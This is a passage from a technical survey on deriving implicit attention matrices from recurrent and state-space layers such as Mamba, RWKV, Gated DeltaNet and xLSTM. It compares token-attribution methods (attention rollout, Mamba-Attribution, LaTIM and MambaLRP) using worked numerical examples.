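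Griffin can still produce an erased token because it computes r_t and i_t separately. A token with r_t near 1 and i_t near 0 shrinks the state and writes almost nothing to it, so the entries in its column are close to zero.

### RWKV's weighted average

RWKV's core, called WKV, computes a weighted average of the current and earlier values in each channel. The 2023 version that Zimerman and colleagues analyse gives token j the weight e^{k_j}, where k_j is a key computed from the input, and reduces the weight by a learned rate w for each position of distance. The current token gets a learned bonus u in place of the distance penalty. As a matrix,

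α̂_ij = e^{k_j − (i−1−j)w} / D_i for j < i, and α̂_ii = e^{u + k_i} / D_i

where D_i is the sum of the numerators in row i. This follows from the formula for the WKV operator. The matrix that Zimerman and colleagues print, in both versions of their paper, has k_t where k_j belongs. Taken literally, with t as the output position, it would weight earlier tokens by distance alone.

These rows are positive and sum to 1, as softmax rows do, but they don't depend on a query. Two earlier tokens keep the same ratio of weights at every later position, since both weights shrink at the same rate w. This learned rate doesn't depend on the input, so a token affects the weights of earlier tokens only through D_i. If the other keys stay fixed, a token's own weight limits how much removing it can change the other weights, as in a softmax head. The hidden erasure that S6 permits therefore can't happen inside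 this version of WKV. A token with a large key and a value of zero can still lower the other weights while contributing nothing, but its own large weight is visible in the matrix.

The gate is a sigmoid, which gives H = diag(σ(r)) α̂. RWKV computes the gate, keys and values from a blend of each token's vector with the previous one, a step called *token shift*. Zimerman and colleagues keep the blending in the gate and keys, where it only changes frozen numbers, but drop it from the values "for simplicity". They could have kept it there too, because token shift over the values is a convolution of length two, which a matrix with two non-zero diagonals can represent, just as M does for the convolution in Mamba. Without that matrix, H attributes each token's whole value to that token, even though part of the value came from the previous one.

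### RetNet, HGRN and the inventory

The same approach extends to RetNet and HGRN with little extra work. RetNet's core, retention, compares queries with keys and multiplies each comparison by a fixed decay for every position of distance. The decay is 1 − 2⁻⁶ ≈ 0.984 in the first head, so a token's weight there halves about every 44 positions, whatever the tokens in between contain. The RetNet paper already writes retention as a matrix R, which Zimerman and colleagues multiply by a diagonal matrix holding the gate and the normalisation. HGRN uses the recurrence h_t = f_t h_{t−1} + i_t c_t, with sigmoid gates f and i and a SiLU-activated input c. Its core matrix has entries (f_{j+1} ⋯ f_i) i_j, and the output gate and SiLU add a diagonal matrix on each side.

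| Architecture | Recurrent core | Output gate | Folded into the matrix | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | S6, several state numbers per channel | SiLU | Convolution, SiLU, S6, gate | Input and output projections, biases |
| Mamba-2 | S6 variant with one input-dependent decay factor | SiLU | As Mamba, plus normalisation | Input and output projections, biases |
| Griffin | RG-LRU, one state number per channel | GeLU | Convolution, RG-LRU, gate | Projections, biases, MLP layers |
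| RWKV (2023) | WKV, a normalised average with fixed decay | Sigmoid | WKV, gate | Token shift over values, projections, MLP layers |
| RetNet | Retention, with fixed decay per head | SiLU | Retention, normalisation, gate | Output projection, MLP layers |
| HGRN | Recurrence with sigmoid forget and input gates | SiLU | SiLU on the input, recurrence, gate | Projections, biases |

An MLP is a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Griffin's attention layers don't appear in the table because they have ordinary attention weights.

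Zimerman and colleagues justify dropping the projections by noting that they don't mix tokens, but the projections do mix channels, and this affects token scores. If a token contributes 5 to one channel and −5 to another, an output projection that adds the two channels will cancel these contributions. In principle, the projections could be kept. The exact link from token j to token i would then be a matrix that acts on the token's whole vector, applying the input projection, then a diagonal matrix containing H_ij for every channel, then the output projection. This would require a separate matrix for every pair of positions.

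The ICLR appendix distinguishes *explicit* attention models such as transformers, which compute their matrix, from *implicit* ones such as Mamba, Griffin and RWKV. It classes S5 as an *attention tensor* model, because S5's state mixes channels and one matrix per channel can't describe it. A Mamba block with its projections included would belong in the same category as S5. Mamba has one matrix per channel only because Zimerman and colleagues set the projections aside.

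### Credit for the gate

The gate appears as a coefficient in all of these matrices. For example, a classifier might read "the film was not good". By the later layers, the vector at "good" contains information about "not", and the gate computed from that vector might close a channel that carries positive sentiment. The row for "good" in H would then shrink in that channel for every token. The token "not" would have decided the outcome through the gate but would receive no credit for it, and any contribution it made through the main branch would shrink too.

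The choice of which factor to freeze is a convention. The gate branch ends in SiLU, so the gate's value at position i is σ(z_i)·z_i, where z_i is the input to the activation. One could instead freeze the S6 output s_i along with σ(z_i) and write y_i = (s_i σ(z_i)) · z_i. This is also an exact matrix-times-input form, but the matrix is diagonal, so each position gets all the credit for its own output and earlier tokens get none. That makes it a poor explanation of a recurrent layer, even though it is algebraically valid. Neither this matrix nor H divides the credit between the two branches, which is a question for relevance propagation.

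The frozen quantities in a Mamba-2 block are therefore Δ, B and C in the recurrence, the sigmoids in Z, the gate and the normaliser. Including the rest of the block gave the matrix better columns and more complete scale factors, but it also increased the number of input-dependent quantities that receive no credit.

### How much the architectures share

The architectures share a linear state update and surrounding steps that act as diagonal or banded matrices. Zimerman and colleagues credit Hyena, an earlier architecture built from long convolutions and gates, with the idea of composing layers into one input-dependent operator. Their contribution is to apply this idea in reverse, deriving the operator from trained layers designed for other purposes.

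Calling all the resulting matrices "attention" uses the word loosely. Ali and colleagues require an attention matrix to depend on the input, which excludes S4. But if S4 has an input-dependent gate on its output, the matrix for the whole layer, H = W′α, changes with the input even though α doesn't. The condition then no longer supports the distinction they drew between S6 and gated models with fixed weights.

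The entries also mean different things in different models. Before gating, the entries of an RWKV row are nonnegative and sum to 1, and the squares of a Griffin row's entries sum to at most 1. A Mamba row can contain entries of any size and sign. For their side-by-side heat-maps, Zimerman and colleagues apply softmax to the transformer's rows and rescale absolute values for the other models, as in the S6 heat-maps. They report that all the models look similar to transformers, with links between distant tokens more apparent in deeper layers. The pattern over depth is informative because the scaling is the same within each model, but the general resemblance is weaker evidence because the processing removes signs and differences in scale.

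*Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) makes a similar-sounding claim, arguing that a simplified Mamba layer can carry out linear self-attention if its parameters are chosen suitably. That claim is about specially constructed layers. The implicit matrix exists for any trained Mamba layer, even one that does nothing like looking up a key.

### Layers since 2024

Recurrent layers have changed since this work. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) lists RWKV-7 among the models that use a form of the *delta rule*, so the WKV matrix above describes an older generation of RWKV. According to *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), 48 of the 64 layers in the language model Qwen3.6-27B are Gated DeltaNet, which is also based on the delta rule, and the other 16 are standard attention.

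*TokenGate* (2026), a method for dropping unneeded prompt tokens, has to treat Gated DeltaNet layers differently because they have "no attention weights". As with Mamba, this is true of what the layer computes, and one can still derive a matrix. The layer stores associations between key vectors k and value vectors v in a state matrix S:

S_t = g_t S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ, with output o_t = S_t q_t

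The gate g_t fades the whole state, and the bracket removes whatever S had stored under the new key before the layer writes the new value there. Unrolling gives token j's value the weight

P_ij = (g_{j+1} ⋯ g_i) · β_j k_jᵀ (I − β_{j+1} k_{j+1} k_{j+1}ᵀ) ⋯ (I − β_i k_i k_iᵀ) q_i

This gives one number for each pair of positions in each head. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Linear Attention*, write the same matrix in closed form with β set to 1, along with the matrices for RetNet and Mamba-2, to design faster layers.

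Erasure in this layer depends on how similar the keys are. For example, with unit-length keys, k₁ · k₂ = 0.8, β = 1, no fading, and a query equal to k₁, token 1 has a weight of 1 before token 2 arrives and 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 afterwards. Even if token 2's value is zero, so that it contributes nothing itself, it removes 64% of token 1's weight. A token with a key at right angles to k₁ would have left that weight unchanged. Freezing the coefficients hides this erasure, as it does in S6.

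Extending P to the whole layer would follow the same pattern as in Mamba. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) describes a typical DeltaNet layer, in which the values pass through a convolution and SiLU before the recurrence, and the output is normalised. These steps would add Z and M on the right of P and a diagonal matrix on the left. Gated DeltaNet would need another diagonal matrix on the left for its output gate. The queries and keys also pass through convolutions, but these would affect only the frozen coefficients and so add no further matrices.

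The same holds for xLSTM, a modern revision of the long short-term memory network. *Tiled Flash Linear Attention* (2025) describes how its mLSTM layer updates a matrix memory, C_t = f_t C_{t−1} + i_t k_t v_tᵀ. Before normalisation, token j's value therefore has the weight (f_{j+1} ⋯ f_i) i_j (k_j · q_i) in the output at position i. The layer also accumulates the keys alone in a second state, n_t = f_t n_{t−1} + i_t k_t. The dot product n_i · q_i is the sum of the weights in row i, so dividing by it would make the row sum to 1. The original *xLSTM* (2024) paper already writes the layer in a parallel form, with a table of gate values for every pair of positions, to speed up training.

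As of October 2026, no published work appears to have extracted such whole-layer matrices from Gated DeltaNet or xLSTM to explain a model's outputs. The closest recent method, *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), does not use the matrix. It runs the model twice on the same fixed response, once with the original prompt and once with chosen tokens masked by an end-of-sequence token. It then passes the difference in the response's log-probability backward, dividing the change at each operation among the inputs that changed. For a product, it credits each factor with its own change times the average of the other factor over the two runs. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, this gives credit to the keys, queries and gates as well as the values.

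The token scores sum to the measured difference. Masking only token 2 in the S6 example, with a reference token that writes nothing and leaves the state unchanged, would give token 2 a score of −0.764, the full change its presence makes to the output, whereas the frozen matrix α gives it +0.018. When several tokens are masked together, the scores depend on the rule for splitting joint changes and on the choice of reference.

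Liang and colleagues compared their method with FlashTrace, an earlier attribution method for long responses, on Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and attention layers. Their method did better on 9 of 13 tasks by one deletion score and on 12 by another. This gain can't be traced to how their method treats gates and keys, because the two methods also differ in many other ways and Liang and colleagues didn't test theirs with gates and keys frozen.

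## From layer matrices to one score per token

Every channel of every layer has its own whole-layer matrix H. Pitorro and Treviso (2025) point out in *LaTIM* that this is already too many matrices to inspect by hand in a Mamba model with 370 million parameters, which has 48 layers and vectors of 1,024 channels. Each block doubles the width, so one input produces 2,048 matrices per layer and about 98,000 in all. Getting one score per token requires combining the channels within each layer and then combining the layers.

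### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema designed *attention rollout* for transformers, and Ali and colleagues adapted it to Mamba. In each layer, they average the S6 matrices α over all channels and add the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and represents the skip connection. They then multiply the results across the Λ layers:

A_λ = I + (average of α over the channels of layer λ)

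ρ = A_Λ ⋯ A_2 A_1

Rows correspond to outputs, so the last layer's matrix goes on the left.

Multiplying the layer matrices accounts for the mixing of tokens from layer to layer. With two layers, token j's score in the row for position i is Σ_k (A_2)_ik (A_1)_kj, which sums over every route from j to i through a position k. If the second layer puts a large weight on position 5, and the first layer filled position 5 mostly from token 1, then most of that weight goes to token 1.

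One row of ρ gives the token scores for a prediction. For a language model it is the last row, because the model predicts from the last position. Ali and colleagues mostly worked with image classifiers, which cut a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. An extra *classification token* (CLS) collects information for the classifier, so Ali and colleagues read its row and stretch the scores back over the picture as a heat-map. These models scan the patches in both directions, and the method adds the two directions' matrices before the multiplication. Averaged over the test set, the patches nearest the CLS token had the most influence, so part of a patch's score may come from its position rather than its content.

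If two layers both had the matrix from the three-token S6 example as their channel average, the last row of ρ would be 0.62, 7.42 and 1.21. Token 2 would get 80% of the total, although its value was only 0.01 and it contributed least to the S6 output y₃. This happens because rollout multiplies weights together without using the values that those weights multiply.

### What rollout loses

This rollout uses only α, so it leaves out the convolution, SiLU and the gate. A rollout of the whole-layer matrix H includes them, but it is guaranteed to match the model's computation only if every channel in a layer has the same matrix, each block's input and output projections cancel out, and there is no normalisation between blocks. Trained models meet none of these conditions.

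Averaging over channels can hide a real link. Suppose a token's entry is +0.5 in one channel and −0.5 in another. The average is 0, but if the token's values in those channels are 2 and −2, it contributes +1 to both. Averaging also shrinks an entry that is large in only a few channels. An entry of 2 in one channel and 0 in the other 2,047 averages to about 0.001, which is negligible next to the 1 from the identity.

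That 1 is also a problem because it is the same in every layer and for every input. The skip connection passes each vector on unchanged, but the entries of α apply to numbers inside the block, which the output projection rescales before they join the skip connection. Doubling the weights that read out S6's state and halving the output projection would leave the model's outputs unchanged, but it would double every entry of α while the identity stayed at 1. In the two-layer example, token 3's share of the last row would fall from 13% to less than 6%. Rollout scores therefore depend partly on how training happened to divide the scale between these two sets of weights.

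Griffin and RWKV also have MLP layers, which rollout leaves out. An MLP can't bring in information from a new token, but it can suppress the part of a position's vector that came from one token and strengthen the part that came from another. The block's own projections can do this too, so the problem also affects pure Mamba models, which have no MLP layers.

Zimerman and colleagues use the same procedure with H in place of α. This gives each layer's matrix better columns but keeps the averaging and the fixed identity. Rollout also doesn't depend on which output one wants to explain, so the token scores are identical for two competing next words.

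### Mamba-Attribution

To explain a particular output, Ali and colleagues adapted Transformer-Attribution, a method that Chefer, Gur and Wolf published in 2021. For each attention layer of a transformer, that method computes

β = I + average over heads of (∇α ⊙ R)⁺

Here ∇α holds the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to each attention weight, and R holds each weight's LRP relevance score. The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication, and ⁺ replaces negative numbers with zeros. Multiplying the β matrices across layers, as in rollout, gives the token scores.

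*Mamba-Attribution* replaces this with

β̃ = I + ((average over channels of ∇ŷ) ⊙ (average over channels of α))⁺

where ŷ is the block's output before it joins the skip connection. Ali and colleagues take the gradient at this output and not at the attention matrix. They also replace the LRP scores R with α itself, because they found that this gave better maps. Mamba-Attribution therefore involves no relevance propagation, despite its ancestry.

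The change of gradient makes the method coarser. Chefer and colleagues' gradient has a separate number for each pair of positions, so it can raise the score of one link and lower that of another. The gradient at the block's output, averaged over channels, has one number per position. Ali and colleagues' formula doesn't specify whether this number scales a row or a column of α, but in either case it can't single out one link. They chose the block's output to account for both S6 and the gate, but a gradient taken there measures only how later layers use that output. The block's own gate affects the score only if the matrix includes it, as H does.

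The formula also averages the gradients and matrix entries over channels before multiplying them, whereas Transformer-Attribution multiplies first. For example, if two channels have gradients of 1 and −1 and matrix entries of 0.5 and −0.5, multiplying first gives 0.5 in both channels and an average of 0.5, while averaging first gives 0 × 0 = 0. The formula can't multiply channel by channel because the block's output has half as many channels as its S6 layer.

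Both methods clip negative numbers to zero, so a token that lowered the class score gets the same score as a token that did nothing. In a review containing "not good", the word "not" might be strong evidence against the positive class and still score zero. Mamba-Attribution's formula also omits the token's value, so clipping can remove the wrong links. With a gradient of 1, a matrix entry of 0.5 and a value of −2, the token lowers the class score by 1, but its link gets +0.5. With an entry of −0.5 and the same gradient and value, the token raises the class score by 1, but clipping removes its link. Ali and colleagues found that Mamba-Attribution performed worse than Transformer-Attribution in their tests, and they suggest that it may need further adjustment.

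### LaTIM's vector for each pair of positions

Pitorro and Treviso's method, LaTIM, avoids averaging over channels by keeping a vector for each pair of positions and reducing it to a number only at the end. They take the idea from work on transformers by Kobayashi and colleagues, who measured the size of each weighted value vector and not just the weight. LaTIM covers both Mamba and Mamba-2.

As in the whole-block matrix, u_j holds token j's main-branch values and f_d is the filter's weight on the token d places back. The convolution carries token j to position j + d as the piece f_d u_j, which the recurrence takes on to output position i with weight α_{i,j+d}. In each channel, the part of the S6 output at position i that came from token j is

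v_{i←j} = Σ_d α_{i,j+d} · SiLU(f_d u_j)

(The indices in the published formula are misaligned, so its sum, as written, starts at position j + 1 and omits j.) S6 also has a learned direct link from its input to its output at the same position, which the derivations so far have left out. LaTIM adds this link to the diagonal of α.

The last steps apply the gate and the output projection:

T_i(x_j) = W_o (z_i ∘ v_{i←j})

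where z_i holds the gate's values at position i, ∘ multiplies channel by channel, and W_o is the output projection. T_i(x_j) is a vector with as many channels as the model's own vectors, and it represents what token j added to the block's output at position i. For Mamba-2, Pitorro and Treviso also multiply by the normalisation layer's scaling factor, which they hold constant. They drop any offset from that layer because it belongs to no token.

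Because T includes both projections, contributions from two channels cancel in T only if they cancel in the model. Contributions of 5 and −5 cancel if the output projection adds the two channels, but become 10 if it subtracts the second from the first. Including the projections in H would require a matrix for every pair of positions. LaTIM needs only a vector for each pair because it applies the projections to the token's actual values.

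This still takes a lot of memory. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and vectors of 1,024 channels, each layer has about 500,000 token pairs, or about half a billion numbers. Explaining a single output position takes only 1,000 of these vectors per layer.

### The SiLU problem

The formula for v_{i←j} is an approximation, because SiLU of a sum differs from the sum of the SiLUs. At position 2 of the running example, the convolution adds 0.32 to −0.30, and SiLU turns the total into 0.01. Applying SiLU to each piece gives 0.185 and −0.128, which add up to 0.058, nearly six times too much. Carried through to the block's output at position 3, whose true value is 0.120, the difference looks like this:

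| Treatment of SiLU | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen sigmoid, as in H | 0.207 | −0.140 | 0.053 | 0.120 |
| SiLU on each piece, as in LaTIM | 0.229 | −0.117 | 0.054 | 0.165 |

The tokens rank the same, but LaTIM's scores add up to 37% more than the block's output. This is a hard case because two large pieces nearly cancel.

Pitorro and Treviso found that applying SiLU to each piece gave lower error in every layer than polynomial approximations of SiLU around zero, up to third order. They did not include the frozen sigmoid in the comparison, although it splits the sum exactly. Freezing the sigmoid would add no new kind of assumption, because LaTIM already freezes the gate and the selection parameters, yet they treat SiLU as the obstacle to an exact decomposition.

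For a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, they report the average difference between each layer's true output and the output rebuilt from the pieces. It was 0.21 in the first third of the layers, 0.45 in the middle third and 0.57 in the last. They call the error minimal but don't give the typical size of the outputs, so it's hard to say whether 0.57 is small.

They also built an exact version by gradually removing SiLU from the main branch during further training. This eliminated the approximation error and hardly changed translation quality, with a COMET score of 83.3 against 83.6 for a model that had the same extra training but kept SiLU. The exact model's scores matched reference word alignments no better than those of the model with SiLU (both had an error rate of 0.46), so the approximation seems to have done little harm, at least on this task. However, the exact scores apply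 to the retrained model, so explaining an existing model still requires using the approximation or freezing the sigmoid.

### From vectors to scores

Pitorro and Treviso offer three ways to turn T_i(x_j) into a number:

- The *norm* is the length of the vector.
- *ALTI*, which Ferrando and colleagues developed for transformers, measures how much the block's output y_i would shrink without the token's vector: ‖y_i‖₁ − ‖y_i − T_i(x_j)‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. It sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1.
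- *ALTI-Logit* multiplies the vector by the output embedding of a chosen word, which gives the amount that the vector adds directly to that word's score.

An example with two channels shows how much these can disagree. Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (3, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), which sum to the block's output, (2, 1).

| Measure | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 3 | 1 | 1 |
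| ALTI | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Projection on a word with embedding (1, 0) | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Projection on a word with embedding (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The norm counts token 2 as much as token 3, although token 2 works against the output. ALTI clips token 2 to zero, so it loses negative evidence, as Mamba-Attribution does. It also gives tokens 1 and 3 equal credit, because part of token 1's vector only offsets token 2's. The projection keeps the sign, and its scores depend on which word is being explained.

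The norm and ALTI scores apply to a single layer, so they don't explain the model's answer. For translation, Pitorro and Treviso report results from whichever layer did best, and for a copying task they used the layer where they had seen the model copy. The method gives no way to pick the layer on a prompt without a known answer. Each score is also for a position in that layer, and the vector at that position already contains information from earlier tokens.

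The skip connection around the block causes less trouble than in rollout, mainly because Pitorro and Treviso leave it out of their formulas for Mamba, although they include its share when they describe the decomposition for transformers. The norm and ALTI scores in the Mamba formulas therefore describe only what the block adds, even when that is small compared with the vector it is added to.

ALTI-Logit does give one score per token for the whole model. For each layer l, it computes the direct effect Δ of each position on the chosen word's score. It then passes this credit down to the tokens with a matrix R, which is a rollout over the layers below, and adds up the layers:

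C = Σ_l Δ^(l) R^(l−1)

Each row of contributions in this rollout's matrices sums to 1, so a layer's scale no longer depends on how training divided it between two sets of weights.

ALTI-Logit loses some of the same information as rollout because it uses R, which reduces each pair of positions in the lower layers to one unsigned number that doesn't depend on the chosen word. Suppose a block in layer 20 reads "not" from a position's vector and lowers the score of "good". ALTI-Logit credits the position with the right negative amount, but then divides that amount among the earlier tokens according to how much each added to the vector, whether or not layer 20 used what they added. If a long description supplied most of the vector and "not" only a little, the description gets most of the credit. Layer-wise relevance propagation avoids this because it passes credit back through the operations that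 used each part of the vector.

LaTIM also keeps Δ, B, C and the gate frozen, so all three measures give a score of 0 to a token that erases the state but writes nothing to it.

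## Relevance propagation through the Mamba block

LRP needs a rule for each operation that conserves relevance as it is passed backward. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built MambaLRP by applying Gradient × Input to the whole Mamba block and checking whether each operation conserves relevance. The linear operations (the projections, the convolution and the addition at the skip connection) conserve it, except that a learned bias absorbs a share that belongs to no token. SiLU, the S6 recurrence and the multiplication by the gate violate conservation.

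For each failure, they derive a *residual*, the difference between the relevance below the operation and the relevance above it, and then change the backward pass to make the residual zero. In the formulas below, f is the output score and R(y) = y · ∂f/∂y is the relevance of a number y.

### SiLU

The activation computes y = x · σ(x). By the product rule,

R(x) = R(y) + ∂f/∂y · σ′(x) · x²

The last term is the residual. At x = 1, with ∂f/∂y = 1, the output is 0.731 and the residual is 0.197, so Gradient × Input gives a score of 0.928.

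Dividing by R(y) shows that relevance changes by a factor of 1 + x(1 − σ(x)). For positive x this factor never exceeds about 1.28, so the error is modest. For negative x the error can be much larger. Below x ≈ −1.28 the curve's slope is negative, which makes the factor negative too. At x = −2, for example, the output is −0.238 but the score is +0.182.

The repair is to treat the sigmoid as a constant, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues write as

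y = x · [σ(x)]_cst

With the sigmoid frozen, R(x) = R(y) for every x. On the main branch, this sigmoid equals the corresponding entry of Z, the diagonal factor in the whole-block matrix H.

### The selective recurrence

A token affects the output of S6 through the value it writes and through the coefficients the layer computes from it. Gradient × Input includes both effects, but the output is a sum of the written values only.

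To isolate the error, the proof in *MambaLRP* compares two groups of numbers in the unrolled recurrence. One group holds x_t and h_{t−1}, and the other holds h_t and y_{t−1}, which are the numbers they feed into. The coefficient C_{t−1} complicates this, because the layer computes it from x_{t−1}, which is in neither group. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues therefore append a copy of each input to the state, so that C_{t−1} can depend on h_{t−1}. This changes the notation but not the layer's output. With θ_t = (Ā_t, B̄_t, C_{t−1}), the result is

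R(x_t) + R(h_{t−1}) = R(h_t) + R(y_{t−1}) + ε_t

ε_t = ∂f/∂θ_t · (∂θ_t/∂x_t · x_t + ∂θ_t/∂h_{t−1} · h_{t−1})

The residual ε_t contains only derivatives of the coefficients, so it would be zero in S4, where the coefficients are fixed.

The three-token example shows how large it can be. Suppose each step size is softplus of a linear function of the token's vector, with no offset, and B and C stay at 1. The scores for y₃ are then:

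| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.164 | −0.164 | −0.084 | −0.084 |
| Frozen coefficients | 0.122 | 0.018 | 0.100 | 0.241 |

The output is 0.241, but the Gradient × Input scores sum to a negative number. Token 2's negative score does reflect a real effect, because a larger step size at token 2 would erase more of token 1. Freezing the step sizes corrects the sum but also discards this information.

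MambaLRP freezes all three coefficients:

h_t = [Ā_t]_cst h_{t−1} + [B̄_t]_cst x_t

y_t = [C_t]_cst h_t

The layer is now an ordinary linear recurrence and the proportional rule applies to it. When the state is a single number, the explicit rules are

R(x_t) = (B̄_t x_t / h_t) · R(h_t)

R(h_{t−1}) = (Ā_t h_{t−1} / h_t) · R(h_t) + R(y_{t−1})

With several state numbers, the rules divide R(y_{t−1}) among them in proportion to what each contributed to y_{t−1} through C.

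In the example, h₃ starts with a relevance of 0.241. The old state h₂ contributed 0.141 of this and token 3 contributed 0.1, so they receive those amounts. Token 2 contributed 0.02 of the 0.155 in h₂, and token 1 contributed the rest. Dividing 0.141 in the same proportions gives 0.018 to token 2 and 0.122 to token 1. These are the contributions in the last row of the S6 matrix, but the backward pass computes them without building the matrix.

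The paper is inconsistent about C. Its equations freeze C, but its pseudocode for the Mamba block detaches only Ā and B̄. This matters because C_t is a linear function of the input at position t. If C_t isn't frozen, Gradient × Input sends R(y_t) back through the state and the same amount again through C_t. In the example, token 3 would receive an extra 0.241 and the scores would sum to 0.481. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report that relevance summed to roughly the output score in their tests, which would be surprising if every S6 layer doubled it. The pseudocode probably omits a step that their experiments included, but it is worth checking that any implementation detaches C.

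### The gate

Once the SiLUs and S6 are linear, the block multiplies two linear functions of the same input, y = z_A · z_B, where z_A is the S6 output and z_B is the gate. Gradient × Input then counts the output once for each factor:

R(x) = R(y) + R(y)

If x = 3 and the two branches compute 2x and x, the output is 6 × 3 = 18. The gradient of 2x² at x = 3 is 12, so the gradient × input score is 12 × 3 = 36. The residual is 36 − 18 = 18, which equals the output.

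MambaLRP treats half of the product as a constant:

y = 0.5 · z_A z_B + 0.5 · [z_A z_B]_cst

This halves the gradient and brings the score back to 18. In explicit form, R(z_A) = R(z_B) = 0.5 · R(y).

Freezing one of the factors would also conserve relevance. The three-token example, in which the gate at position 3 is 0.5, shows what each choice does to the scores:

| Treatment of the gate | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
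|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate frozen, as in H | 0.207 | −0.140 | 0.053 | 0.120 |
| Half to each branch, as in MambaLRP | 0.104 | −0.070 | 0.087 | 0.120 |
| S6 output frozen | 0 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.120 |

The middle row is the average of the other two. The gate branch reads only the current position, so its half of the relevance goes to position 3, while the main branch spreads its half over all three tokens. The half-and-half rule changes which token ranks second and increases the relevance of the most recent position.

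Rezaei Jafari and colleagues give two reasons for splitting the relevance equally. First, an equal split keeps the direction of the gradient. If the main branch has value x₁ and the gate has value x₂, the gradient of x₁x₂ is (x₂, x₁). The equal split halves this vector without changing its direction, while freezing the gate gives (x₂, 0). Second, the equal split did better than freezing the gate in their perturbation tests. They didn't test freezing the S6 output because this would cut off the branch that carries information from distant tokens.

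Neither reason shows that the two branches deserve equal credit. The product rule gives equal shares to any two factors, whatever each does in the model. Results published under the name *MambaLRP* may also not all use this equal split, because *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) describes MambaLRP as detaching the gate and sending all the relevance down the main branch, the alternative that the original paper rejected.

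The half-and-half rule doesn't account for what a gate suppresses. Suppose the S6 output in one channel is 5 and the gate is 0.01. The gated output is 0.05, and each branch receives half of its relevance. A gate of 1 would have given an output of 5, but the explanation doesn't show the 4.95 that the gate removed. In "the film was not good", a gate that halves a positive channel because of "not" passes some relevance back towards "not", but a gate that closes the channel completely passes back none.

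### Normalisation and convolution

Mamba language models normalise with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Gradient × Input loses nearly all relevance at this step, as it does in LayerNorm. If the entries have mean square m and the stabilising constant is ε, the fraction of relevance that remains is ε/(ε + m), which is about one part in 100,000 when m = 1 and ε = 0.00001.

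MambaLRP uses the fix that Ali, Schnake and colleagues designed for transformers, which treats the normalization divisor as a constant. RMSNorm then multiplies every entry by the same constant, so each entry's relevance passes through unchanged. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, so its rule moves some relevance between entries.

The convolution is linear, and for language models Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use the plain proportional rule. In a vision model they replace it with a generalised version of the LRP-γ rule, which reduces the very large scores that appear when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron's total is positive, the rule multiplies every positive contribution by 1 + γ before distributing the relevance. If the total is negative, it does the same to the negative contributions.

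The proportional rule turned contributions of 6 and −5.8 into shares of 120 and −116. With γ = 0.25, the value used in *MambaLRP*, the positive contribution becomes 7.5, the total becomes 1.7, and the shares become 17.6 and −13.6, which still sum to 4. However, the scores no longer correspond to the linear function the layer computed, and the user has to choose γ and the layers that use it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tried applying γ to all eight combinations of the input projection, output projection and convolution, and kept it only in the convolution, which gave the best perturbation score. They saw no clear benefit in language models.

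### One forward pass and one backward pass

Nobody has to program the explicit rules to use MambaLRP on a language model. Automatic differentiation libraries such as PyTorch have a *detach* operation, which leaves a number as it is in the forward pass but stops gradients from flowing through it. The procedure is:

1. In each SiLU, detach the sigmoid.
2. In each S6 layer, detach Ā, B̄ and C after computing them and before running the recurrence.
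3. At each gate, compute the product, multiply it by 0.5, and add 0.5 times a detached copy.
4. In each normalisation layer, detach the divisor.
5. Run the model on the prompt and choose a score f, such as the logit (the score before softmax) of one candidate next word.
6. Compute the gradient of f with respect to the token embeddings, multiply it by the embeddings entry by entry, and add up the entries for each token.

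The detached model gives the same outputs as the original but different gradients. For SiLU, the published algorithm detaches the ratio SiLU(x)/x, which equals the sigmoid except at x = 0, where the ratio is undefined. Detaching the sigmoid directly is therefore safer.

The backward pass is linear in the gradient it starts from, so the scores for the difference between two words' logits equal the difference between their separate scores. A user can therefore examine why the model gave one word a higher logit than another, which isn't possible with attention rollout.

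On a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that MambaLRP took an average of 0.43 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.76 for plain Gradient × Input and 2.2 for attention rollout. Integrated Gradients, which evaluates gradients at many points between a reference and the input, took 22.8 seconds with 30 points. MambaLRP was probably faster than plain Gradient × Input because detached branches need no gradients. With Mamba's optimised GPU code, both methods took about 0.03 seconds. The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, so memory use grows with prompt length and model size. Users also need access to the model's internals, which rules out proprietary models behind an API.

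### The same linearisation of S6

With frozen coefficients, S6 computes y_i = Σ_j α_ij x_j, where α is the implicit attention matrix and now counts as a constant. The derivative of y_i with respect to x_j is therefore α_ij. If g_i is the multiplier that arrives at y_i from the layers above (the gradient of f with respect to y_i in the detached model), the chain rule gives

R(x_j) = x_j Σ_i g_i α_ij

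MambaLRP and the attention-matrix methods therefore linearise S6 in the same way. The matrix methods start from α, while LRP multiplies α by the values x_j and the multipliers g_i.

The multipliers matter when a later layer depends on the difference between positions. If the layers above compute y₃ − y₂ in the three-token example, then g₂ = −1 and g₃ = 1. Token 1 has a weight of 0.135 in y₂ and 0.122 in y₃, which nearly cancel to give a score of −0.013. Token 2's score is −0.002 and token 3's is 0.100. The scores sum to 0.085, which is y₃ − y₂. Attention rollout does not use the multipliers and would give tokens 1 and 2 large scores, since both have substantial weights in both rows.

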